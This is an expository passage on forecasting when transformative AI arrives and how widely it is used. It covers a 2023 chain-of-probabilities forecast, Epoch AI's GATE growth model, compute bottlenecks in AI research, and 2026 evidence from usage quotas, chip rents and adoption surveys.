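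Some steps may also be unnecessary. The paper includes robots because many jobs are physical, and it invites readers who disagree to set that step to 100%. It includes faster learning because people take decades to master skilled trades, with each attempt building on the last. An AI cook can't bake a hundred soufflés one after another any faster than a person can. Critics answered that thousands of copies of an AI can practise at once and share what they learn, a possibility the paper lists but treats as uncertain.

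The biggest disagreement of this kind is over what counts as transformative AI. An AI that surpassed every scientist but cost $1,000 an hour would fail the paper's test, although it might transform the world through a few inventions. It could meet Karnofsky's criterion about scientific work, which has no condition on price. Removing the cost and robot steps raises the product to about 4%, and also removing chips and power raises it to about 9%. The paper uses the strict definition because the contest's definition required AI to do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost. It describes AI that falls short, including AI that automates all driving, as amazing and quite likely to arrive.

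Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also applied their method to 2100 to show that it doesn't always give a tiny number. They dropped the learning step, raised the cost step to 75% and the chips and power step to 99%, and got a probability of 41%. This shows that the structure alone doesn't determine the result, but it isn't evidence that the figures for 2043 were right.

### The steps in December 2026

The forecast can't fail or succeed until 2043, but several of its steps already look different.

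| Step | Forecast in 2023 | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithms | 60% | Too low for work on a computer; unsettled for the rest |
| Faster learning | 40% | Overtaken for work on a computer; unsettled for physical skills |
| Cost | 16% | Overtaken for many tasks that AI can do |
| Robots | 60% | Still restrictive |
| Chips and power | 46% | Lower levels reached; higher ones still restrictive |
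| Regulation | 70% | Too early to judge |
| Other delays | 70% to 95% each | Too early to judge |

In 2023 the paper could cite AI's unreliability and self-driving cars that had taken years longer than promised. Waymo has since built a large robotaxi service. METR reported in November 2026 that public models succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours. Developers train such models in far less time than a person needs to learn the job, then run as many copies as their chips allow.

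The cost step has changed most. GPT-5 needed at most about 170 trillion operations a second to match a person on METR's software tasks, according to the token-based method used for digital workers. That is nearly 60 times less than the lowest level in the paper. But the estimate covers only tasks GPT-5 could do, and its hourly cost rose steeply as those tasks got longer, according to Ord's figures. The price of AI that can do nearly everything is therefore still unknown.

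Chip production has also grown faster than the paper required at its lower levels. The paper required 1 million wafers over five years, or 200,000 a year, by the late 2030s. If Dean's figure of 25 million H100-equivalents for 2026 is about right, this year's AI chips took roughly 200,000 to 500,000 wafers, depending on how much computing power newer designs get from each wafer. AI chips were already using more than 10 gigawatts at the end of 2025. But setting the first three levels to 100% raises the step's probability only from 46% to 48%, because the paper already treated them as almost certain. The next level, 2 million wafers a year and 100 gigawatts, matters more. At growth of 25% to 65% a year, wafer production would get there in about three to ten years, so the paper's 34% now looks too low.

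Producing enough robots is harder. The paper calculates that for AI to do a tenth of the world's work, about 40 million new robots would be needed a year, each costing at most $200,000 and lasting 20,000 hours. For comparison, Tesla took 13 years from launching its first car to making a million cars in a year.

Governments have started to intervene in AI, but so far have mostly caused short delays or added costs. The paper predicted a much stronger reaction once AI threatened most people's jobs, and that prediction hasn't been tested yet.

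Faster progress on the early steps should also change the estimates for the later ones. The paper expected transformative AI to arrive, if it arrived at all, in the last five years before the deadline, when even a short delay would make it miss the deadline. It put the chance of a severe war at 40% and the chance that such a war would delay AI past the deadline at 75%, which gives a 70% chance of avoiding that outcome. If AI seemed likely to become transformative around 2033, there would be less time for a war to start beforehand and ten years to recover from one.

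If a forecaster now gives 90% each to algorithms and learning, gives 80% each to cost and to chips and power, and leaves the other steps unchanged, the product is about 12%, or 30 times the original. Raising the war step to 90% gives 15%, and also removing the robots step gives 25%. These inputs are judgements, but they put the result within the judges' original range without assuming that any step is certain.

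### Using the method

A chain should have few steps, because small errors in the same direction accumulate. If a forecaster sets every probability 10% too low in relative terms, the product is 27% too low after three steps and 65% too low after ten. It is better to combine steps that depend on the same unknown. For example, cost and chips both depend on how much computing AI needs. The forecaster can estimate the combined probability for each value of the unknown and then average the results.

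Forecasters also need to write down, for each step, what they assume has already happened and by when. "No war" could mean no war at all, no war before the AI exists, or no war that delays it past 2043, and these have very different probabilities.

Suppose a forecaster wants the chance that at least 300,000 patients will use the home dialysis machine by year 4. The price has a 70% chance of falling far enough. If it does, factories have an 80% chance of keeping up, and if they do, the regulator has a 60% chance of allowing that many patients. Multiplying these probabilities gives about 34%. But if the original machine falls short, the slower version that needs fewer filters might have a 20% chance of reaching 300,000 patients. Adding this route gives 34% + 66% × 20%, or about 47%.

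Each figure should also have a range. If the three steps could plausibly be as low as 50%, 60% and 40%, or as high as 85%, 90% and 80%, the product for the original machine runs from 12% to 61%. The extremes are unlikely if the errors are unrelated, and much more likely if one mistake, such as misjudging the price of filters, affects several steps.

A chain of conditional probabilities gives the probability of passing only one threshold. In the 2023 paper, AI that did half of all valuable work for $25 an hour would have counted the same as no AI at all. A deployment forecaster should therefore repeat the calculation for several thresholds, such as 5%, 20% and 50% of the work, since each needs a different price, a different number of chips and perhaps different laws.

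## Combining limits in models of investment and growth

A chain of conditional probabilities treats each limit as something AI either overcomes by a given date or doesn't. But the limits also change one another from year to year. Revenue from AI funds more chips, while a shortage of chips can slow the research that would make AI cheaper. A growth model can represent this feedback with equations for how much an economy produces each year and how much of that output it invests in producing more later.

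*GATE* (2025) describes the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, which Epoch AI released in March 2025. In the model, investment buys chips and pays for research on chips and software. Both increase effective compute, the amount of computing multiplied by software efficiency. More effective compute lets AI do more kinds of tasks and more of each, so output rises, and part of the extra output pays for the next round of investment. An imaginary planner divides output between investment and consumption to make people as well off as possible over time. By default, the planner knows exactly how AI will develop.

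### From investment to effective compute

Research makes chips and software more efficient, with diminishing returns. For computing per dollar, *H*, the equation is:

> yearly growth of *H* = *θ* × *R*^*λ* × *H*^(−*φ*) × ceiling factor

Here *R* is research spending, *φ* determines how much harder progress gets as chips improve, and *θ* fits the equation to the current rate of progress. The default for *λ* in Epoch AI's documentation is 0.14, so ten times as much spending speeds up progress by only 38%. The last term represents physical limits:

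> ceiling factor = (log *H*max − log *H*) / (log *H*max − log *H*₀)

By default, the ceiling on chip progress is 100,000 times as much computing per dollar as the chips of early 2025. After a 1,000-fold improvement, chips have covered three of those five factors of ten, so the ceiling factor is 0.4 and progress runs at 40% of the speed it would otherwise have. Software follows the same kind of equation, with a ceiling of a 10,000-fold improvement. Better software helps every existing chip immediately, whereas better chip designs help only as companies install new chips.

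Installing chips quickly brings an adjustment cost, the extra cost of expanding production quickly instead of gradually. If *s* is the computing added per year as a share of the existing stock, the model's equation implies that each unit costs this many times its normal price:

> ((1 + *as*)^*χ* − 1) / (*χas*)

The default for *a* is two years, roughly the time it takes to build a chip factory. The exponent *χ* determines how steeply costs rise. Its default is 4, and Epoch AI considers values from 3 to 5 plausible.

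| Computing added per year, as a share of the stock | Cost multiple, *χ* = 3 | *χ* = 4 | *χ* = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 1.7 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 50% | 2.3 | 3.8 | 6.2 |
| 100% | 4.3 | 10 | 24 |
| 200% | 10 | 39 | 156 |

These costs look too steep. World AI computing capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year. With the default settings, and allowing for the 30% of capacity that the model retires each year, that growth would make each unit cost about 15 times its normal price. Yet Gundlach and colleagues found that hardware was getting cheaper. One reason for the mismatch is that the equation counts extra computing from better chips as expansion, although better chips don't require more factories. Epoch AI chose the exponent by judgement, reasoning that chip production is harder to expand than most other production.

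The model also caps total computing at the point where its heat would damage the environment. The default cap is about 400 million times the AI computing capacity running at the end of 2025, so it hardly affects forecasts for the next few years.

### From effective compute to output

The range of tasks that AI can do depends on the largest training run so far. By default, AI can do every task once a run reaches 10^36.5 operations, adjusted for software progress. Epoch AI took this number from a 2020 estimate based partly on the human brain, and it allows anything from 10^33 to 10^41. AI does about 10% of tasks until training reaches around 10^30.5 operations, and each tenfold increase after that adds about 15 percentage points. Using a hundred times more computing to run a model can substitute for a tenfold increase in training, up to a limit.

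The number of digital workers on a task is the computing available for it divided by the computing that one worker needs. That requirement ranges from 10^15 operations a year for the easiest task to 10^24 for the hardest. An H100 performs about 3 × 10^22 operations a year. At the start, one chip could run about 1,000 workers on a task halfway along the scale, but one worker on the hardest task would need about 30 chips. AI that lacks the training for a task can sometimes make up for it with extra inference. If the task calls for a training run ten times larger than any so far, each worker then needs 100 times as much computing.

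Human and digital workers then produce output together with ordinary capital such as buildings and machines:

> output = constant × (combined work)^0.65 × (capital)^0.35
>
> combined work = (average over all tasks of *Tᵢ*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*)

*Tᵢ* is the amount of task *i* that people and AI do. In GATE, *ρ* is always negative, which makes the tasks complements, so doing more of one is worth less if the others don't also increase. A hospital with unlimited automated diagnosis, for example, still can't treat more patients without more nurses. The more negative *ρ* is, the more the remaining human tasks hold back the whole economy.

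The next table shows the most that output could rise, relative to an economy without AI, if AI did unlimited amounts of every task it can do. The calculation uses these equations and assumes that capital is fixed and people stay in their old jobs.

| Value of *ρ* | AI can do 50% of tasks | AI can do 90% of tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −0.2 (weakest complementarity considered) | 9.5 times | about 1,800 times |
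| −0.65 (default) | 2 times | 10 times |
| −5 (strongest considered) | 1.09 times | 1.35 times |

With strong complementarity, AI that does nine-tenths of all tasks would raise output by only about a third. If workers can move to the tasks that AI can't do, as they can by default in GATE, the two default figures rise to about 3 and 45. Investment in buildings and machines would raise output further, but rapid investment also has an adjustment cost. Spending an amount equal to the entire capital stock in one year would increase the stock by only about 73%, before depreciation.

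### Regulation and other missing limits

GATE has no equation for legal rules. Users can represent some of them by capping the size of training runs or adding a cost through a tax on hardware, but they can't directly represent a town's ban on data centres or a regulator's decision to approve AI for only some patients. Epoch AI mentions that the model could be extended to include rules that keep AI out of occupations such as law.

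The model also leaves out shortages of training data and treats electricity only as part of the general difficulty of expanding. It assumes that software can replace people in every job, including physical jobs that would need robots. These simplifications make automation look too easy. Others lead GATE to underestimate AI's contribution to growth, such as the omission of technological progress outside AI, which means AI can't speed up growth by helping to discover new medicines or materials.

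The model has a planner but no companies or prices. Real companies duplicate one another's research and capture only some of the benefits of their discoveries, so they may invest less than the planner would. Companies also don't bear all the harm from accidents or misuse, which could lead them to invest too much. Optional settings in the model reduce the return on research or make the planner unsure how many tasks AI will ever be able to do. In one of Epoch AI's examples, investors start with a 50% probability that AI can never do more than half of all tasks, and invest less until AI passes that point.

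### The default results and the world in 2026

Epoch AI's summary of the results, also called *GATE* (2025), reports that investment in computing could exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times its level at the time. During automation, the economy would grow by roughly 6% to 60% a year, 2 to 20 times its recent average of about 3%. The model's planner invests before most of the benefits arrive because it foresees them. With the default settings, it immediately devotes 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, to AI.

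In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, an episode of their podcast, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin put world growth in GATE's default scenario at 23% for 2027. The paper's main text gives no growth figure for that year, so the number presumably comes from the interactive version, which they used.

Actual investment is much lower than the planner's. If the world adds about 25 million H100-equivalents in 2026, they would cost $750 billion at *GATE*'s price of $30,000 per H100, or about 0.7% of world output. This estimate is rough, because newer chips cost less per unit of computing while buildings and power equipment add to the cost, but it is far below 10%.

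There is also little sign of the growth in the default scenario. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected AI to raise output by 0.8% over the next three years. If the world economy is still growing at about its usual 3% a year, its growth rate would have to rise almost eightfold within a year to match the default scenario.

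Benzell and Fradkin put the chance of growth that fast in 2027 at about one in a thousand. Productivity would have to rise sharply in nearly every industry, including mining by hand and cleaning, and Fradkin doubted that the world could expand housing or change medical research so quickly. They also objected to using one value of *ρ* for every pair of tasks. Nobody knows how well trimming hedges can substitute for driving a bus, and there is no reason to expect the same answer for cutting and washing hair. A fixed *ρ* also means that AI's relationship to human work never changes, but an AI that handles routine work might first make experienced staff more valuable and later replace them.

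The reviewers' most damaging criticism of Epoch AI's model concerns the link between computing and automation, which Epoch AI assumed because there was little evidence to measure it. When the reviewers changed the setting for how early automation begins, the surge in growth moved from 2027 to 2028. Even with the highest training requirement allowed, the model produced 10% growth by about 2030. No setting they tried produced a world without rapid growth, so the model can't help a forecaster judge how likely that world is. The reviewers were more positive about the calculation of digital workers and about the distinction between training and inference, which economic models had mostly ignored.

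Epoch AI makes several of the same points. It says the results depend on the assumptions, are not its own forecasts and should not be read as precise predictions. The results for the first years are particularly unreliable because the planner can reorganise the world's investment overnight. The model is more useful for showing how the rest of the economy responds when one setting changes. Epoch AI says the training requirement, the start of automation and the returns to research matter most.

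### Compute as a bottleneck in AI research

GATE's loop runs through the whole economy, so it includes slow steps such as building factories. A shorter loop runs inside AI companies, where AI helps researchers write better software, which makes better AI. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this shorter loop would produce a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress keeps speeding up even if the number of researchers and chips stays the same. Their condition multiplies the strength of each link:

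> (return to research) × (gain in research from better AI) × (gain in AI from better software) > 1

The return to research is set at about 1, because software efficiency and the resources devoted to research had both been roughly tripling each year. AI's ability is measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. For the feedback loop between AI ability and software research to sustain itself, those 4.5 points would have to double research productivity, which means raising it by about 15% per point.

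The best available estimate is lower. Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive after the index had risen 16 points, a compound gain of 9% per point. At that rate, doubling software efficiency raises research productivity by about 48%. AI then still speeds up progress, but each round of improvement leads to a smaller one. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, which would make the loop weaker still. But the 9% is an average over more than a year, and they expect the gain per point to be rising, so the loop could already be stronger than the average implies.

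A shortage of compute could weaken the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Researchers need chips to test ideas, and in 2024 about 90% of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments and other work besides final training runs. AI that proposes ten times as many ideas won't produce ten times as many discoveries if there are only enough chips to test the original number.

Better algorithms may also need more training compute before they help much. The paper illustrates this with an extreme case, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute:

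> capability = (the smaller of *A* and *T*) × *T*

If *A* and *T* are both 100, capability is 10,000. Making the algorithms ten times better changes nothing, because the compute, *T*, is still 100. Doubling the compute as well raises capability to 40,000. Gundlach and colleagues found that past algorithmic progress had indeed helped large training runs much more than small ones. But researchers may have looked for methods that work at large scale because they expected to have more chips each year. If the number of chips stopped growing, they might find different methods.

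The loop can also stall because AI improves only part of the work. If two steps each use half of the computing, eliminating almost all the computing in one of them only roughly doubles overall efficiency. AI might also get much better at improving AI, mathematics and other work that is easy to check, without getting much better at most jobs. In that case, a forecast of faster AI research would be of little use for predicting how many businesses will use AI or how much the economy will grow.

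### What infrastructure can run

Better software creates a possible gap between the AI that developers know how to build and the AI that data centres can run. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, measures this gap with "physical headroom", calculated for the date when software would first be good enough for AGI:

> headroom = computing that infrastructure can supply / computing that AGI needs

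With a headroom of 2, there is twice as much computing as AGI needs, and with a headroom below 1, AGI has to wait. In Burtsev's example, superintelligence needs 100 times as much computing as AGI, and computing capacity grows at a continuous rate of 0.25 a year, or about 28% annually. If *F* is the headroom, infrastructure can run superintelligence after:

> ln(100/*F*) / 0.25 years

In the scenario Burtsev uses for this example, software takes 11.8 years to get from AGI to superintelligence. The last column of the table replaces the assumed growth rate with the recent rate of 2.6-fold a year.

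| Headroom | Years until infrastructure is ready | Delay to superintelligence | Years until ready at 2.6-fold growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 10.1 | None | 2.6 |
| 2 | 15.6 | 3.8 years | 4.1 |
| 0.75 | 19.6 | 7.7 years | 5.1 |

With a headroom of 0.75, AGI itself also arrives 1.2 years late. If computing kept growing at its recent rate, infrastructure would be ready well before the software in all three cases, so the delays occur only if that growth slows sharply.

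Infrastructure matters much more if software improves quickly. In Burtsev's fastest scenario, software takes less than half a year to get from AGI to superintelligence. Even with a headroom of 8, infrastructure would delay superintelligence by almost ten years at the assumed growth rate, and by about two years at the recent one. A forecaster who expects very fast software progress therefore has more reason to study power connections and chip factories than one who expects slow progress.

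Burtsev presents the hundredfold gap and the growth rate as illustrations, not estimates. The calculation also assumes that software keeps improving on schedule while there are too few chips to run the AI it describes. A real shortage would probably slow software progress too, because an AI that nobody can run can't help design its successor. Burtsev acknowledges that computing can affect research in this way but leaves the effect out of the example.

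The time needed to develop and release a new model can also limit growth. If it takes six months, and each improvement leads to another 1.5 times as large, the gains can grow at most 2.25-fold a year. Adding researchers or chips can't raise that maximum unless it shortens the six months.

### Whether software can get round scarce compute

Both sides of this dispute accept that AI speeds up some research, but they disagree about how far extra thinking can replace experiments. The combining formula from GATE shows how much this affects the speedup. Suppose thinking and experiments have equal weight, and AI makes thinking unlimited while the compute for experiments stays fixed. Research then speeds up at most 2.9-fold if *ρ* is −0.65, and at most 15% if *ρ* is −5. If *ρ* is zero or higher, the speedup has no maximum. Cunningham and colleagues report that the one attempt to estimate this relationship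 from AI companies' data was inconclusive.

People who expect software to get round the shortage can point out that better judgement reduces the number of experiments, and therefore chips, needed for each discovery. In a comparison of research decisions by AI and by human researchers, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the company's 2025 models. More efficient software also reduces the computing needed to run AI once it has been developed. If it cut the requirement in Burtsev's example to a third of its previous level each year, infrastructure with a headroom of 2 would be ready for superintelligence in 2.9 years instead of 15.6.

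The opposing argument is that AI has improved while compute has grown several-fold a year, so nobody has seen how fast software improves without that growth. Keeping compute growing takes money, electricity and public consent. Even small obstacles to selling AI would reduce the revenue that pays for the next chips. A rule that limits who can use AI could therefore also slow research, and a forecaster who treats regulation as a separate step would miss this.

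Published forecasts of AI progress vary widely, partly because they are about different events. In a 2025 study by METR, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would start growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster (a generalist with a strong forecasting record) gave 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI could build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. These forecasts could all be right, because an AI might replace human researchers without speeding up progress much if the supply of chips is what limits it.

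AI companies could narrow the disagreement by giving some research teams more compute and others more researchers or AI assistance, then comparing their progress. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest the cheaper test of asking research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling the researchers alone would bring most of the gain from doubling both, research could probably continue at a good pace even if chips were scarce. If neither would help much without the other, forecasts of AI progress should stay close to forecasts of chip supply.

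## Checking forecasts against the AI people can use

Forecasters can often identify which limit is holding AI use down right now by looking at prices, quotas and the terms on which companies offer their products, provided they also consider what else might explain them. They can't identify it from growth models.

### Signs of each limit

| Sign | Limit it suggests | Other possible cause | Useful check |
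| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Queues, quotas or rising prices | Capacity | Flat-rate plans that lose money on heavy users | Do quotas loosen when new chips arrive? |
| Falling prices and low use | Weak demand or slow change inside organisations | Hidden costs, such as checking the AI's work | Does a further price cut raise use? |
| Falling prices and rising use | A cost limit that is loosening | A temporary promotion | Does use hold up when the promotion ends? |
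| Sales only in some places or to some users | Regulation or the developer's own restrictions | A gradual launch while the company adds chips | Do competitors sell similar products there? |

Quotas are the easiest of these signs to misread, because a company may set them to control costs even when it has enough chips. In Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, the AI policy expert Lennart Heim explains that a subscriber who uses AI ten times as heavily costs the company roughly ten times as much. A company selling a $20 flat-rate plan therefore has to limit use even when chips are idle. A limit that tightens only at busy times is better evidence of a shortage, because a token costs about as much to produce at night as during the day.

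Computing shortages don't always raise list prices. Heim thinks AI companies currently prefer usage limits to price rises, so that everybody gets some access. Companies can also keep the price the same but give subscribers a version that uses less computing, by sending easy questions to a smaller model or shortening the model's reasoning.

Chip rents are a better sign of chip scarcity than token prices, because better software can make tokens cheaper even when chips are scarce. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, rents for Nvidia's B200 chips rose 48% between late August and late November 2026, while Anthropic's token prices fell 49%.

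### Rationing in 2026

In late March 2026, some of the heaviest users of Anthropic's Claude reported reaching their five-hour usage limits within 20 minutes. The company told subscribers that they would use up their limits faster at peak hours. On May 6 it announced a deal to use all the computing capacity of SpaceX's data centre in Memphis, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic raises Claude Code usage limits, credits new deal with SpaceX* (2026). The same day, Anthropic doubled the five-hour limits for Claude Code, its coding agent, and stopped reducing them at peak hours. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* attributes the change to this and other recent deals.

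Forecasters are unlikely to get a much more direct test of a capacity limit than this. The company obtained more computing capacity and immediately let its customers use more, so capacity had been the binding limit for those who kept hitting the old quota, though not for the many subscribers who never reached it.

Later changes are harder to interpret. Anthropic raised weekly limits for Claude Code by 50% on May 13 in a temporary promotion. In an announcement quoted by Reece (2026), it said that from September 14 the limits would permanently be 25% above the old standard, a level 17% below what customers had at the time. A forecaster would record an increase if they compared September with April, but a cut if they compared it with August. At the end of October the company dropped the five-hour cap for verified accounts on its $200-a-month plan but left weekly limits unchanged, according to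 EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026).

Even very large customers met limits. According to *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta* (Constantin, 2026), Google capped Meta's use of its Gemini models because demand exceeded capacity, and Meta told its staff to conserve tokens. Meta could have paid for more, so price did not limit its use.

In November, free users of the Chinese company DeepSeek reported reaching a daily limit after less than two hours, with a notice attributing it to busy servers. Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power* adds that DeepSeek had announced no new policy and offered no paid plan for consumers. The notices suggest a shortage of computing power, but a daily limit would also be a natural first step towards charging users.

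OpenAI's decision in March to close Sora, its video service, also has two plausible explanations, scarce computing power and falling demand. The company said it had to make trade-offs on products with high compute costs, according to CNN's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video app just months after launch*. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that all the leading AI companies were short of processing power and that Sora's downloads had fallen 45% by January. Both explanations are probably right. When chips are scarce, a company compares products by what they earn per chip, as the dialysis company compared machines by profit per filter. A video app with a shrinking audience does badly on that measure, while OpenAI's coding assistant had grown to four million developers a week.

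### Falling chip rents

One of the signs changed in November 2026, when contract rents for Nvidia's B300 and GB300 chips fell 10%, the first monthly fall on record for most contracts. The research firm SemiAnalysis, which found the fall, attributes it to new supply, not weaker demand, according to 华尔街见闻's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. SpaceX cut its rents for small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour per chip to between $10 and $12. The Information reported that some AI developers were renting out servers they didn't need.

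Much of the new supply won't run until 2027. SpaceX is building up to 3 gigawatts of capacity, and buyers can already reserve 20,000 GB300 chips for use from February. A lower rent for a February lease mainly reflects the supply people expect by then. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, was meanwhile looking to rent GB300 chips for the company's own AI, and would consider only chips that were already switched on.

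Musk says that rents are still rising for large clusters with fast connections, and falling mainly for clusters of fewer than 5,000 chips that don't need such connections. SpaceX rents out large clusters, so he has a financial interest in this claim. The claim also fits poorly with what happened when Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200 chips. SpaceX offered them to new tenants at about $5 an hour, 23% below the market rate. But the H200 is an older chip, so its price is weak evidence of demand for the newest ones.

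One chip's rent can mislead even about other chips of the same generation. In the week to November 28, the implied rent of the B200 rose by 4.7% while that of the B300 fell by 5.7%, according to EconoTimes. The short-term market had also been nearly inactive for most of 2026, because AI companies and cloud providers had tied up almost all new chips in contracts of up to five years. With so few deals behind them, short-term prices were a weak guide to the shortage.

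Regulation moved some of this capacity from one group of users to another. After new US export rules, about 300 megawatts of computing that had been rented to overseas customers needed new tenants. That is enough power to run about 176,000 chips at 1,700 watts each. The rules were aimed at Chinese AI companies that rented chips in Southeast Asia, so they tightened the capacity limit for those companies and loosened it for American ones without changing the worldwide total.

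### The gap between top and cheap models

Where chips are available, cost still decides which version people choose. Artificial Analysis' *Meta* gives these results from late November 2026 for three of Meta's models, each at its highest setting:

| Model | Score on the Intelligence Index | Cost per task | Minutes per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Muse Wonder | 44 | $6.95 | 18.0 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 37 | $2.39 | 15.1 |
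| Muse Ember | 36 | $0.14 | 4.2 |

Muse Wonder scores eight points higher than Muse Ember but costs about 50 times as much per task, a difference of $6.81. Whether the higher score is worth the extra money depends on the value of the buyer's time. For someone who earns $60 an hour, $6.81 is just under seven minutes' pay, so an employer would gain by choosing Wonder if it saved that person more than seven minutes of corrections per task. Someone planning a holiday would seldom pay $7 more for a slightly better answer, and a company that offers its chatbot for free has even less reason to.

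Muse Wonder is Meta's best model in this comparison but far from the best in the world. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the same index in November. People who use the cheapest models are therefore much further behind the best AI than they are behind Muse Wonder.

### Who can use the strongest models

Developers also keep some versions from most people. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Muse Spark 1.3 in early September, the highest setting was in limited release and had no announced price. *Meta Sparks A Price War* reports that Meta had opened paid access to an earlier model, Muse Spark 1.1, only to customers in the United States, who had to join a waiting list. Anthropic's pause on general releases and OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6 also kept models from most people, though for different reasons.

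A waiting list alone doesn't show what is limiting access. Meta offered Muse Spark 1.1 free in its own app at the same time, so it had no general objection to the public using the model. But developers can use far more tokens than people chatting in an app, so a shortage of chips could still explain the list. Capacity would be the more likely reason if Meta had opened access abroad soon after installing more chips, and the law would be the more likely reason if it had done so only after a foreign regulator's decision.

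### Whether most people will get a smaller, rationed version

These observations support the common prediction that a few rich companies will use the best AI while everyone else gets a small model with a quota. Epoch AI expects something similar if demand for computing outgrows supply: the largest models would be reserved for the most productive work, such as coding, and everyday users would move to smaller ones. The seven-minute comparison shows why, since a software company can easily afford $7 a task but almost everyone else would find it expensive.

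But Epoch AI also expects smaller models to match today's best ones quickly. For example, Meta made the highest setting of Muse Spark 1.3 available only to a limited group. About two months later, by November 9, anyone could use Meta's Muse Ember, which scores one point lower and costs about a seventeenth as much.

Willison (2026) describes another model, Qwen 3.8 27B, which has 27 billion parameters and scored within a point of models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion. Its developer has published the weights, so people can run it on their own computers, where no company can impose a quota. At half a byte per parameter, it needs about 14 gigabytes of memory, which a good laptop has.

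The constrained version may therefore be mostly a delayed version of the best one. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of about four months since January, a slightly wider gap than in October 2025. The delay can be longer. In May 2026, Epoch AI's highest-rated open model, Kimi K2.6, scored close to what GPT-5 had achieved nine months earlier.

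A delay matters more when AI is improving faster. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every three months, a model four months behind can do tasks about 40% as long as the best model can, and one nine months behind can do tasks an eighth as long. Neither delay matters much to someone who wants help with a letter, but either might lose business for a company that competes to write software.

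The prediction that people will get a smaller, rationed version probably holds on any given day but underestimates what they will be able to do a year later. It is strongest for long agent tasks, which use so many tokens that even a cheap model needs a quota, and for services such as video that use a lot of computing per customer. Sora's users lost the service entirely, rather than getting a smaller version from OpenAI, and had to find a competitor's.

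### What adoption surveys count

Quotas and prices only provide information about people who already want AI. Surveys can cover everyone else, but each one measures something different. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). The share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. The bureau asks whether a business has used AI recently and gives each business equal weight, whether it has five staff or 50,000.

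Gallup surveys employees instead, so a person can count as a user even if their employer has bought no AI tools. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) reports that in the third quarter, 53% of employees used AI at work at least a few times a year and 16% used it daily.

The two results are compatible because large firms employ so many people. Suppose a country has 90 firms with 10 workers each and 10 firms with 500 each. All the large firms and 15 of the small ones use AI. That is 25% of firms, but they employ 87% of the workers. If 60% of their workers use AI, then 52% of the whole workforce does.

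McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37%. Even a tiny effect counts, and managers may find it hard to separate AI's effect from that of other changes. The companies that answer a consultancy's survey are also unlikely to be typical.

None of these surveys measures how heavily people use AI. Token use had been growing about tenfold a year in the figures that Epoch AI collected, while the number of businesses using AI has been rising gradually. Most of the growth in tokens must therefore come from heavier use, particularly by agents, and from consumers. Capacity can limit a programmer who runs agents all day, even though doubling the number of chips would make little difference to a shop that has never tried AI.

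### Slow organisations

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, explain why such a shop might take a long time. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products. They expect economic effects to take decades, partly because organisations have to change how they work. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electric motors because their owners first had to redesign the buildings and the flow of work.

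Their other main reason is safety. Where errors are dangerous, people need evidence from real use before they trust a system, and collecting it takes time. Epic, a health software company, sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had done well in the company's own tests. When researchers checked it in a hospital, it missed two-thirds of the cases. The staged supervision in Utah's acne pilot is a way to collect such evidence before doctors reduce their oversight.

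The AI Futures Project replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that people, including doctors and lawyers, already use chatbots at work without waiting for their institutions to reorganise. Aschenbrenner argues in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that fitting today's AI into a company takes a lot of work, but an AI that could join as a remote employee would need little more preparation than a new hire. Companies that had put off using weaker AI might then adopt the stronger kind all at once.

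Gallup's 53% supports the first reply, and McKinsey's flat 37% supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because individual use can spread widely before it changes a company's profits. The high share among computing firms is consistent with both views, since their work is already on computers and they can test a program before relying on it. Aschenbrenner's argument is still largely untested outside software, because few employers have had an AI that could take over a whole job.

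Defaults also affect how fast a better version spreads. In August 2025 Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said that the share of free ChatGPT users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7% within days of the launch of GPT-5, when the company's software began choosing a model for them. Most had not sought out a reasoning model, but more used one once it took no effort. A forecast of slow adoption is therefore safer for changes that each organisation has to make for itself than for changes that a supplier can make for everyone.

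### Revising a forecast when a sign changes

When an indicator changes, a forecaster should first check that it applies to the version of the technology and the users that the forecast covers. Lower rents for small computing clusters in early 2027 matter to a start-up that wants to run an open-weight model, but they matter much less to a forecast of who will use the largest models, which need large, fast clusters.

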